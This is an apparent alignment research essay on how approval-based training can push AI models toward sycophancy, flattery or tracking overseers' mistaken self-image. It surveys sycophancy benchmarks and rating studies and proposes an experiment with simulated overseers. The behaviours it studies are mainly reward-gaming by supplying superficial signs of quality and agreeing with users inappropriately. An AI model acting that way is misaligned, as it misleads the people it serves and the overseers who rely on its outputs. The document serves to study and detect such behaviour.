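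An overseer misled by superficial signs of quality is wrong about the answer but may be right about their own preferences. A policy that learns to supply those signs is closest to a reaction tracker, because its outputs follow the overseer's immediate reaction even when the answer is neither what they believe they want nor what they actually want. But the policy will look to the overseer like an assistant that respects their priorities. Testers should therefore have someone other than the overseer check whether an output fits the overseer's stated priorities, for example by verifying the facts.

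A tester can also check whether an overseer has misjudged an answer or their own priorities by pointing out the answer's errors. Suppose an overseer who says they value accuracy above all prefers a long answer with two errors to a short, correct one. The tester shows them the errors and asks them to choose again. If they switch, they had misjudged the answer. If they still prefer the long one, they may be wrong about their own priorities. Some people will switch only to seem consistent, so the second choice should have consequences, such as deciding which answer goes into a document they have to sign.

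### Asking for truth and rating a truthful assistant

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 short statements that PRISM participants had written about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common stated priority, appearing in 49% of the statements. No other value appeared in more than a quarter, and politeness appeared in about 22%.

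Even the people who mentioned truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert consensus, and others wanted facts that experts or the public might find unwelcome. The statements averaged only 40 words, so they show what came to mind first. Many of the people who didn't mention truthfulness presumably wanted it too, since factuality averaged 88.7 on the same survey's 0-to-100 scale. An open question and a list of sliders will give a tester different pictures of an overseer's self-image, so the tester should choose the format before seeing the ratings.

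Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied how people rate a more accurate assistant in practice. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas. They told an "objective" persona to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and told soft and hard sycophantic personas to validate the user to different degrees. A baseline persona had no special instructions.

The researchers tested the personas on factual questions while a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The objective persona ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the baseline, 45% for the soft sycophant and 9% for the hard sycophant. On ordinary questions without pressure, all four did about equally well.

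In the first of two studies, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one persona and rated it on five-point scales. After adjustment for topic and initial opinions, the objective persona scored 0.78 points lower than the baseline for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Neither sycophantic persona scored detectably higher than the baseline. In the second study, 198 people revised two emails with a persona's feedback. The quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably between personas. The researchers didn't collect the same ratings of the assistant in this study.

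Naveed and Fain's study can't show that people ask for truth and then punish it. The researchers measured accuracy on separate tests, while the participants discussed questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Participants therefore had little opportunity to reward accuracy. The researchers point out that their results don't mean that people knowingly preferred wrong answers. They also didn't ask participants beforehand whether they wanted an assistant that would challenge them.

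The objective persona also differed in more than accuracy, since it was told to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers brief. Participants may have disliked the disagreement, the manner or the brevity. Brevity alone could account for some of the difference, given how much the PRISM participants rewarded length. Someone who asks for a truthful and polite assistant isn't contradicting themselves by marking down one that seems curt.

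The low ratings suggest that an assistant's manner affects approval. People became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6% with the baseline. If losing confidence feels unpleasant, satisfaction ratings at the end of a chat may reflect that feeling more than any belief about what a good assistant does. To test this, researchers could ask people in advance how much correction they want, then vary the accuracy and warmth of the assistant's corrections independently.

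### Which tracker each kind of approval would favour

Whether approval follows overseers' stated priorities or their immediate reactions depends partly on how developers collect it. The last column of the table below is inference. Of the studies discussed here, only Liang and colleagues' simulated-shopping experiments trained models on more than one of these kinds of approval, and they didn't involve overseers who were wrong about themselves.

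| Kind of approval | What it probably follows | Tracker it would probably favour |
|---|---|---|
| Quick rating | How the answer strikes the overseer, with some influence from stated priorities | Reaction tracker |
| Comparison under instructions | The instructions, plus whatever stands out when two answers are side by side | Depends on the instructions and on how well overseers follow them |
| Written criteria applied by an AI judge | The criteria | Self-image tracker, if the criteria describe the overseer's taste |
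| Considered audit | The evidence the auditor has | Preference tracker if the auditor has records of use, otherwise self-image tracker |

Details unrelated to content can affect a quick rating. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes an experiment that varied how long people waited for an answer's first word. Those who waited two seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful than those who waited nine or 20 seconds did. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some raters have no settled view to express, although it accepts that many judgements are stable, especially where one answer is clearly better. Still, the PRISM scores were also fairly quick ratings, and they reflected stated priorities to some extent, so a thumbs-up from the manager could favour either the memo or the slide deck.

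*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 lawyers judge AI-written legal work on 30 tasks. For each task, the researchers told a model to produce excellent, good and intermediate versions. The lawyers either picked the better of two versions or scored each one against a checklist written by legal experts. When comparing versions, they chose the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time and took a median of 1.9 minutes. With the checklist, they gave that version the higher score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, and took 4.7 minutes.

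This suggests that experts respond to something their profession's written criteria leave out, but much of it may have been length, since the better versions were usually longer. By making the weaker version longer instead, the researchers estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing. If that share holds across the whole study, the lawyers would have picked the better version about 56% of the time without any help from length, close to the checklist's figure. Longer legal work may be better because it covers more, so the lawyers weren't necessarily making a mistake.

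The wording of the instructions could change the results of these comparisons. A manager told to "choose the report you would rather receive" may consult their belief about themselves, while one told to "choose the report that would have answered last month's questions" may think about what they used. A tester could check these guesses by giving the two instructions to different groups.

AI judges can follow written criteria quite faithfully. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small AI judges with a marking scheme gave exam answers the same scores as expensive judges did, and didn't favour longer answers. Without the scheme, scores rose and the judges' scores diverged. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), human scores on one set of essays correlated with length at 0.71, and an AI judge was less sensitive to length than the humans were.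 On another set, the AI judge was more sensitive to it.

Other work is less encouraging. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that changing only the order of the criteria altered an AI judge's top choice on 15% to 41% of prompts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, cites evidence that judges favour answers from models in their own family even when the criteria are objective.

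Unlike an exam's marking scheme, which contains the right answers, the manager's criteria would contain only what the manager believes about themselves. A judge that applied them faithfully would therefore reward one-page memos very consistently. A developer who replaces quick ratings with written criteria may end up with an AI that tracks its overseers' self-image instead of their immediate reactions.

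Auditing with more time and care doesn't necessarily bring an overseer's judgments closer to their actual preferences. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that rereading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, while switching between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed. Annotators who agree may be noticing the same faults, or they may be applying the same mistaken standard.

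An audit is more likely to favour a preference tracker if it shows overseers what happens when they use an output. Liang and colleagues point out that a simulation can show evaluators the likely outcome before they give feedback, so they don't have to wait for the real one. A tester could stage a meeting in which the manager gets either the memo or the long report and has to answer questions their boss asked last month. After trying both, the manager chooses which to receive from now on. The result would depend on the questions, so the tester should draw them at random from real meetings instead of choosing ones that only the long report can answer.

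## Telling this behaviour apart from sycophancy

An assistant that sends the manager memos because the manager wrongly believes they prefer memos could be called sycophantic. Developers already test for sycophancy, and they wouldn't need a separate test for self-image tracking if the existing tests also detected it. Whether the existing tests detect it depends on the definition of sycophancy each test uses.

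### What counts as sycophancy

The broad definition of sycophancy, seeking approval in unwanted ways, seems to cover a self-image tracker that learned from approval. It gets the manager's approval by writing memos that serve them worse than long reports would. Whether this counts as "unwanted" is somewhat doubtful, though, because the manager would say that memos are exactly what they want.

In practice, researchers usually measure something narrower. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues ran four tests on five assistants from 2023:

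- The assistant commented on an argument, poem or maths solution, and the researchers checked whether its comments became more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it.
- The user questioned a correct answer. One model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- The user hesitantly suggested an answer. Suggesting a wrong one lowered accuracy by up to 27%.
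- The user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, and the researchers counted how often the assistant repeated the error.

In every test, the user reveals an opinion or makes a mistake, and the researchers judge the response by a standard that shouldn't change as a result, such as the facts or the quality of a poem. But the manager may only ask for this week's report, without doing either. The memo they get praises nobody and contains no false statement, so none of these tests would detect a problem.

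*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that researchers use the word for very different behaviours. It sorted these by whether the AI responds to the user's positions or to the user as a person, and by whether the AI does so openly or through things like tone and omission. Open agreement with a user's error on a checkable question was covered in 44 of the papers. Only one covered outputs that quietly adapt to assumptions about the user's competence or status, which is probably the closest category to self-image tracking. The memo might belong in another category, which includes adopting a user's stated preference, but so would the work of any assistant that correctly follows someone's tastes.

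Ye and colleagues also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). About 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but the experts disagreed about what it is. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. On average, they rated unwarranted praise 1.74 and deferential language 0.21. They didn't rate self-image tracking, but these scores suggest that many wouldn't call a plain, well-written memo sycophantic.

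These disagreements affect test results. Ye and colleagues point out that the SycEval benchmark ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while the ELEPHANT benchmark ranks it as the least. SycEval measures whether models give in to factual challenges, and ELEPHANT measures how they respond to people seeking advice. A developer who reports low sycophancy may therefore not have tested for anything like the manager's problem.

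### Self-image and face

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect sycophancy where no fact is at stake. They used the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the favourable self-image a person wants upheld in conversation. They define social sycophancy as preserving a user's face too much, by affirming the user or avoiding any challenge to them.

Describing face as a person's "desired self-image" can lead readers to confuse it with the person's beliefs about their own preferences. A manager may want people to see them as fair but have no belief about which reports they prefer, or may believe they like short reports but take no pride in it. An assistant could protect this manager's face by telling them they handled a staff dispute well, but this would not show whose idea of a good report the assistant follows.

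Face and self-image overlap when a person's belief about themselves is flattering, such as "I can take blunt criticism". Harsh comments on that person's draft would support their belief that they are tough but undermine their belief that they write well.

ELEPHANT measures four behaviours. Validation means affirming the user's feelings or perspective, indirectness means hedging instead of giving clear guidance, and framing means accepting the user's assumptions without question. The fourth, moral sycophancy, means taking the user's side in a conflict whichever side they are on. For each of the first three, a model's score is

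S = average over all prompts of (s_model − s_human)

Here s is 1 if GPT-4o judges that a response shows the behaviour, and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.5 means the model showed the behaviour 50 percentage points more often than people who answered the same questions.

Across 3,027 requests for advice, 11 models from 2025 or earlier validated the user in 72% of responses, compared with 22% for people. The models avoided direct guidance in 84% of responses, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%.

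A model might affirm a user because its moral views differ from those of the people in the comparison, so the researchers tested moral sycophancy separately. They took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers had been judged not at fault. They had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's side. On average, the models told both parties they were not at fault in 48% of the pairs. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for a small Llama model.

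The framing measure could detect some self-image tracking. If someone writes "I only ever need one page, so how should my team report to me?", an assistant that doesn't question the premise would count as accepting the framing. But most people express their tastes as instructions, and an assistant that questioned every instruction would be too annoying to use. The measure also can't show which premises about a user's preferences are wrong.

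### How affirmation affects people

Being affirmed by an AI changes how people see themselves and how they rate the AI. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 participants. The version published in *Science* in 2026 added a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. When Reddit users had agreed that the writer of a post was in the wrong, the models still endorsed the writer's actions 51% of the time.

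In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a response that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an affirming or a critical AI over eight rounds of chat. Affirmation made people rate themselves about 62% and 43% more in the right in the imagined disputes, and 25% more in the live chats. It also reduced their willingness to make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. They still rated the affirming responses 9% to 15% higher in quality.

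These experiments compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from people disliking disapproval. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" responses as affirming anyway.

As in Naveed and Fain's study, participants didn't say beforehand what kind of advice they thought they preferred, so the ratings don't show whether approval depended on those beliefs or on immediate reactions. To separate the two, a tester needs people who believe they want something other than praise.

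### Predictions for four overseers

Suppose three writers each ask an assistant for comments on a draft with real faults. We measure each writer's actual preference by which comments they use when revising.

- Amira believes she wants blunt criticism, and she is right.
- Boris believes the same about himself, but he uses gentle comments and ignores blunt ones.
- Chloe believes she wants gentleness, but she uses only blunt comments.

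The fourth overseer, the manager, believes they prefer memos but relies on long reports. A flatterer is an assistant that praises people and their work regardless of what they believe they want. Gentle criticism differs from flattery because the assistant still points out the faults.

Bold marks an output that distinguishes a policy from both of the others.

| Overseer | Flatterer | Self-image tracker | Preference tracker |
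|---|---|---|---|
| Amira, rightly believes she wants bluntness | **Praises the draft** | Names the faults bluntly | Names the faults bluntly |
| Boris, wrongly believes he wants bluntness | **Praises the draft** | **Names the faults bluntly** | **Names the faults gently** |
| Chloe, wrongly believes she wants gentleness | **Praises the draft** | **Names the faults gently** | **Names the faults bluntly** |
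| The manager, wrongly believes they prefer memos | **Compliments the manager, in a report of either length** | **Sends a plain memo** | **Sends a plain long report** |

Boris is the most revealing case. A self-image tracker criticises his draft harshly, which looks like the opposite of sycophancy, so it would score very well on a test that counts unearned praise. The preference tracker softens its comments because that suits Boris, and it could lose marks on a test that counts softness as a sign of sycophancy.

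A tester also needs to try the assistant with Chloe, because an assistant that is blunt with everybody would seem to follow Boris's self-image but Chloe's actual preferences, and one that is gentle with everybody would seem to do the reverse. An assistant can be following either the writers' beliefs about themselves or their actual preferences only if its tone changes between the two. If it is blunter with Boris, it is following their beliefs, and if it is blunter with Chloe, it is following their preferences.

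In Chloe's case, the tester must record both whether the assistant names the faults and how kindly it writes, because a grader that scores only warmth could confuse the self-image tracker with the flatterer.

The self-image tracker and the preference tracker can be gentle equally often, so overall rates of gentleness can fail to distinguish them. Suppose 60 of 100 writers are like Amira, 20 are like Boris and 20 are like Chloe. The self-image tracker is blunt with the 80 like Amira or Boris and gentle with the 20 like Chloe. The preference tracker is blunt with the 80 like Amira or Chloe and gentle with the 20 like Boris. Both are gentle with 20% of writers, but the self-image tracker uses the wrong tone with the 40 like Boris or Chloe. The flatterer stands out because it praises all 100 drafts.

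The manager's case avoids the question of tone, but it is harder to predict what a flatterer would do in it. If the manager has said that they like memos, a flatterer that also agrees with stated opinions would probably send one. Only its compliments would then distinguish it from a self-image tracker, so a tester who counted only pages would confuse the two.

### Agreement that isn't warranted

Older tests for sycophancy often counted agreement as a fault even when the user was right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) describes a language-model grader that accounts for whether the user is right. It first gives each of the user's claims one of seven labels, including valid, invalid, contested and unverifiable. It then rates the AI's response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags inappropriate agreement if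 the response fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Its judgments matched those of the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 examples.

The researchers used it to test whether people reward agreement in three public datasets of human choices between AI responses. The choices come from crowdworkers in HH-RLHF, the dataset behind *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, from users of an open website in Chatbot Arena, and from annotators in five countries in Community Alignment. The margin is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

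| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin | Margin for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | −2.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak overall reward for agreement, and some of it was for agreeing with users who were right. For valid factual claims, the margin in favour of agreement was about 14% in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Sharma and colleagues had earlier found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred in HH-RLHF. The newer results suggest that this is partly because users were right.

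The datasets differed most on invalid claims about moral and interpersonal matters, where Chatbot Arena's voters clearly favoured agreement and Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable response. The people, questions and instructions all differed, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered. Still, a developer can't assume that human raters always or never favour flattery.

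Written criteria can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 appealing values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy. They had a model write a grading rubric for each value and another for its opposite, then trained copies of a small Llama model on the scores an AI judge gave using these rubrics. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained on the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, versus 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The copies trained on the values had the higher rate in all 20 pairs, whereas the direction of the difference varied for 20 values chosen at random.

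One of the 20 rubrics, for "user-centricity", rewarded responses that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation". The rubric is usually sensible, but a judge applying it would reward the manager's memo.

### When the assistant has a user profile

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested the effect of giving an assistant information about the user. Their test set, SycoDrift, has 3,298 messages written to draw an AI into agreeing with one of 953 invented people. Fourteen models answered each message with and without a one-paragraph profile of the invented person.

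Placing the profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose for all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the models were probably responding to the match between the profile and the message. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. The invented people expressed their preferences more clearly and consistently than real users do, which probably makes the effect look larger than it is in ordinary use.

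An assistant can also readily learn from a profile what someone believes about themselves. The entry "prefers short reports" records the manager's self-image if it comes from their own account, but it may record their actual preference if it comes from the file server's records. SycoDrift doesn't compare these two kinds of profile, and it measures agreement with claims rather than a choice between outputs. The rise of 6.97 points therefore shows that models respond to information about the user, but not that they follow users' mistaken beliefs about their own preferences.

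### Why checking the truth of claims isn't enough

A grader of this kind has to determine whether the user's claim deserves agreement. When the manager writes "I like short reports", the grader has nothing to check the claim against. Under Bhattacharjee and colleagues' rules, it would probably label the statement an unverifiable claim about personal experience and treat it as reasonable unless it suggested distorted thinking. The grader would then count sending the memo as appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't extend to advice, taste or values when no reference answer is available.

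Often there is no claim to label as true or false. When a manager writes "Please send this week's report" and the assistant answers with a memo, the assistant hasn't agreed with anything. A more accurate grader wouldn't help, because the missing information is about the manager, not the message.

The grader could work if a tester supplied that information. Given the file server's records, it could label "I like short reports" as contradicted by how the manager uses reports, and flag a memo that followed the claim. For silent cases, the tester would have to record the manager's belief about their preference separately from their measured preference, then check which one the output fits. The result would depend on how the tester chose to measure preference, whereas a grader checking the capital of France can use an atlas.

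### Whether people notice

People often notice flattery and complain about it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users complained about stock phrases such as "Perfect" and "Excellent". Some proposed bad ideas to see whether the assistant would object, pretended to be someone else, or asked another assistant the same question. Others noticed that its position changed with the wording of the question. Some people sought affirmation, especially when isolated or coping with trauma.

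The forum's members chose to write about the subject, so their complaints don't show how often ordinary users notice. Ratings from people with no such interest provide better evidence. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), participants read conversations in which the researchers had told a chatbot either to flatter and agree with the user or to challenge them. Participants rated the flattering chatbots as more sycophantic. They thought worse of chatbots that seemed too eager to please, but better of ones that seemed excited about the conversation.

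Those participants were reading other people's conversations. Flattery may be harder to spot when it is aimed at you. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the affirming AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites evidence that people rated sycophantic models as less biased. So users who complain about obvious praise may not complain about agreement that sounds balanced.

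Even so, a suspicious user can catch a flattering assistant, for example by submitting a plan they know is terrible. They can judge the plan without the assistant's help, so they will recognise praise for it as flattery.

Most of these tricks would fail against a self-image tracker:

- A memo contains no gushing phrases.
- If the manager submits a terrible plan, the assistant may reject it, especially if the manager believes they value frankness.
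- Rewording the request won't reveal an inconsistency if the assistant follows the same belief each time.
- If another assistant sends a long report, the manager will probably conclude that the other assistant is worse.

Pretending to be someone else might work better. If the manager used a new account with no profile, they might get a long report and realise that the assistant had been adapting to them. But a good assistant should adapt to its user, so the manager would have no reason to complain unless they already doubted their belief about their own preferences.

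Developers can therefore learn about flattery from forums and ratings, but they are unlikely to learn about self-image tracking that way.

### Whether training against sycophancy would help

Developers already train models to be less sycophantic. This training could reduce self-image tracking, leave it unchanged or make it more likely. The evidence is indirect because none of the studies described here measured self-image tracking before and after such training.

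Training against flattery might also make a model less likely to cater to its overseers' self-image, if both behaviours depend on a general tendency to predict what will please the user and the training weakens that tendency everywhere. Ye and colleagues note that Anthropic used synthetic training data to halve sycophancy about relationships in two models, and reported improvements in other areas too. In Cheng and colleagues' ELEPHANT experiments, training a small Llama model to validate users less also lowered its score for indirectness on advice questions from about 0.73 to 0.36. A model that learns to question users' assumptions might also ask the manager whether one page is really enough.

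Self-image tracking might stay the same because the training examples don't cover it. If every example involves a false claim or undeserved praise, none of them trains the model to handle a request for a report differently. Even behaviours that researchers group together don't always change together. When Cheng and colleagues trained the same Llama model to be less indirect, the share of pairs in which it told both sides of a conflict that they were not at fault rose from 68% to 75%. A technique that adjusts a model's internal activity to make it more truthful also did little to reduce the small Llama model's social sycophancy. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that models represent agreement and praise separately, and that researchers can adjust one without changing the other.

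Training could favour self-image tracking if it removes the influence of people's immediate reactions but not of their beliefs about themselves. Suppose Boris's approval gives a weight of 0.5 to his immediate reaction, 0.3 to his self-image and 0.2 to his actual preference. Praise satisfies only the first, blunt criticism only the second and gentle criticism only the third, so praise gets the most approval. If developers remove the weight on his immediate reaction, blunt criticism gets the most, by 0.3 to 0.2. The AI then stops flattering Boris and starts tracking his self-image, but it still doesn't give him the comments he would use.

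These weights are invented, but replacing quick ratings with a written principle such as "be frank, even if the user won't enjoy it" could produce a similar shift. Naveed and Fain found that people gave lower ratings to a more accurate, less agreeable assistant, which gives developers a reason to rely less on quick ratings. Doing so would be an improvement for people like Amira, who are right that they want frankness.

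Narrow training on factual errors and empty praise seems most likely to leave self-image tracking unchanged. Training on people's stated ideals seems more likely to encourage it, because those ideals are part of what people believe about their own preferences. Training on what people later use could reduce both sycophancy and self-image tracking, but that data is harder to collect.

A developer could check by giving the assistant drafts from people like Boris and Chloe before and after the training. If it becomes blunter with both, it has only changed its tone. If it becomes blunter with Boris and stays gentle with Chloe, it is following their beliefs about themselves more closely, even if its sycophancy score has improved.

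## Testing by training on simulated overseers with known mistakes

Tests on real people always depend on a disputable measure of what those people prefer. Testers can avoid this problem by training an AI on a simulated overseer, a program that gives approval according to known rules. Because the testers write the overseer's actual preference and its self-image, they can check every output against both.

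This experiment is a proposal, and the results given for each condition are predictions. It can show how much approval has to depend on self-image before a policy learns an overseer's mistakes, and whether the policy then makes the matching mistakes with overseers it wasn't trained on. Because the testers decide what the simulated overseers approve of, it can't show that real people approve of whatever fits their beliefs about themselves.

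### Writing the overseer

Suppose the policy writes reports that vary in length, number of sources, charts and hedging, all of which a program can measure. For each feature k, the simulated overseer has a weight v_k for how much it actually prefers more of that feature, and a weight s_k for how much it believes it prefers more of it. The two weights match on most features and differ on the few where the testers introduce a mistake.

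If approval gives self-image a share λ and actual preference the rest, an output's approval score is

A = Σ (λs_k + (1 − λ)v_k) × x_k, summed over every feature k

where x_k is how much of feature k the output has. The overseer compares pairs of outputs by their scores, and the testers fit a reward model to its choices. With enough comparisons, the reward model learns the weight λs + (1 − λ)v for each feature. Training then pushes the policy to add features with positive weights and cut features with negative ones.

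A simulated copy of the manager might prefer longer reports (v = +1) but believe the exact opposite (s = −1). The weight on length is then

λ × (−1) + (1 − λ) × 1 = 1 − 2λ

The weight turns negative once λ exceeds 1/2, and the policy starts writing memos. If the mistaken belief is weaker, with s = −0.5, the weight is 1 − 1.5λ and turns negative only once λ exceeds 2/3.

| λ | Weight on length if s = −1 | Weight on length if s = −0.5 |
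|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 0.25 | +0.50 | +0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 0.6 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| 0.75 | −0.50 | −0.13 |
| 1 | −1.00 | −0.50 |

An overseer that underrates its liking for length, with s = +0.2, still has the sign right. Its policy would favour long reports, though it might give up some length for other features. The experiment therefore needs overseers that are wrong about the direction of a preference as well as its strength.

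*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a mathematical analysis of a related problem, reaches a similar result. With unlimited data and an idealised model, the sign of the raters' average bias determines whether training makes a policy agree with users more or less often.

The testers also have to choose how the overseer turns scores into choices, because a perfectly consistent overseer turns a slight lean towards self-image into a very strong training signal. At λ = 0.55 and s = −1, the weight on length is only −0.1, but an overseer that always picks the higher score would choose the shorter of two otherwise identical reports every time. A Bradley-Terry overseer would choose it 52.5% of the time if the reports differ by one unit of length, and the testers would need roughly 3,000 such comparisons to have a good chance of telling that from a coin toss.

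It would be easier to have a language model play the overseer, but language models have trouble maintaining a mistaken belief. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested models that played students with a particular misconception. Before special training, a small model mostly switched to the right answer whatever feedback it got, even feedback unrelated to the misconception. A simulated manager that dropped its mistaken belief halfway through training would ruin the experiment, and the testers might not notice.

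In the closest existing design, from *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 played a person teaching their preferences to a robot assistant. One version of the person answered truthfully from a fixed profile, and another had instructions to state the opposite of everything in it. An assistant could handle the second version by always reversing their answers, so the proposed overseers are instead right about most features and wrong about a few.

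### Running the experiment

With only one overseer, a policy could learn to write short reports without learning anything about the overseer. The experiment therefore uses many, with different tastes and different mistakes:

1. Create 1,000 simulated overseers. Give each one a profile with a statement of what it likes, which the testers derive from s, and a log of which reports it used, which they derive from v.
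2. Set aside 200 of the overseers for testing. Also pick one feature, such as charts, on which no training overseer is mistaken but some test overseers are.
3. Before any training, record what the starting policy does in conflict cases.
4. Train copies of that policy on the same tasks and profiles, changing only the rule for approval.
5. Test every copy on the held-out conflict cases. In half of them the overseer claims to like less of a feature than it uses, and in the other half it claims to like more.
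6. Repeat the training several times with different random starting points.

The last step is easy to skip, but it matters because a single training run can miss a real effect. In Harris and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, three of the nine runs failed to learn strongly from the description of the evaluator. At that failure rate, a tester who trained one copy per condition would have a one-in-three chance of missing the effect, while three copies would all fail only about 4% of the time.

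The log must also be reliable. If 20% of overseers are mistaken about length and the log is wrong 10% of the time, 31% of the apparent conflicts are false, as with a single measure of a real person's preference. The expected value of v in these apparent conflicts would then be about +0.38 instead of +1, so a policy that accounts for the errors would earn more approval by following the statement once λ exceeded 0.28.

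If only 5% of overseers were mistaken, false conflicts would outnumber real ones, and the policy would earn the most approval by following the statement, even if approval depended entirely on actual preference. A first version of the experiment should use nearly perfect logs and many conflict cases. Testers can make both more realistic later.

### The conditions to compare

| Condition | What approval follows in training | Prediction for held-out conflict cases |
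|---|---|---|
| Self-image | Self-image only (λ = 1) | The policy follows the statement |
| Actual preference | Actual preference only (λ = 0) | The policy follows the log |
| Mixture | Both, with λ at several values from 0.25 to 0.75 | The policy switches from the log to the statement near λ = 1/2 |
| Correct in training | Self-image, which matches actual preference until the test | Approval favours neither |
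| Hindsight | A mixture, after the overseer has seen the outcome | The policy follows the log more often than without hindsight |

The predicted switch at 1/2 assumes that mistaken weights are equal and opposite to the true ones.

In the "correct in training" condition, the statement and the log agree about every training overseer, so a policy gets the same approval whichever one it follows. Friedl and colleagues proved that, for questions of fact, perfect feedback can still produce an evaluation simulator in this situation. The policy's behavior at the test depends on tendencies from its earlier training and on which source was easier for it to use.

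Testers can separate a preference for self-image from a preference for easy evidence by varying which source is shorter. In half the runs, the statement is one sentence and the log is forty lines long. In the other half, one line summarises the log, and the statement is scattered across forty old messages. If the policy follows the shorter source in both halves, it prefers easy evidence and has no particular leaning towards self-image.

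The hindsight condition is based on work by Liang and colleagues, whose simulated customers rated a shopping assistant either immediately or after learning how the purchase had turned out. The researchers scored a purchase's true value as −1 if it failed the customer's requirement and 0 if the customer bought nothing. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. On a scale from −1 to 1, the assistant trained on immediate ratings averaged 0.97 for satisfaction and −0.71 for true value. Training with some hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised true value to 0.18. True value was still 0.12 when the small assistant, rather than a much larger model, simulated the outcomes, so the simulations didn't have to be very accurate.

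Liang and colleagues also tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people. Those who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings gave it 3.74 out of 5 at first, but 2.65 once they learned whether the product met their requirement. The assistant trained with hindsight got 3.69 at first and 3.71 afterward. The regret rate was 64% with the first assistant and 23% with the second.

The researchers assigned each customer's requirement, so no customer could be wrong about what they wanted. Hindsight corrects an overseer's mistake about what it wants only if the overseer judges by what happened, so the proposed experiment needs two versions of hindsight. Suppose approval given when the report arrives has λ = 0.7, which gives length a weight of −0.4. In one version, the overseer sees a simulated meeting in which the memo lacks a figure, and this lowers λ to 0.4. The weight becomes +0.2, and the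 policy should switch to long reports. In the other version, the overseer sees the same meeting but checks only whether the report was as short as it had asked for. λ stays at 0.7, and hindsight should make no difference.

### Reading the results

The clearest support for the argument would be a wide gap between the self-image and actual-preference conditions on overseers the policy hasn't met, with the mixtures crossing over near λ = 1/2. The gap matters more than either figure alone because assistants already tend to do what people ask. The starting policy might follow the statement in 85% of conflict cases, and if training on self-image raised that to 90%, approval would have added little. A fall to 10% after training on actual preference would show that approval can change which source the policy follows.

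The held-out feature, charts, tests how broadly the policy generalises. If the policy follows mistaken statements about length, where training rewarded it for doing so, but relies on the log for charts, it has learned only a few particular corrections, and the argument applies only to mistakes that are common in training. If it also follows mistaken statements about charts, it has probably learned to put overseers' beliefs ahead of their behaviour.

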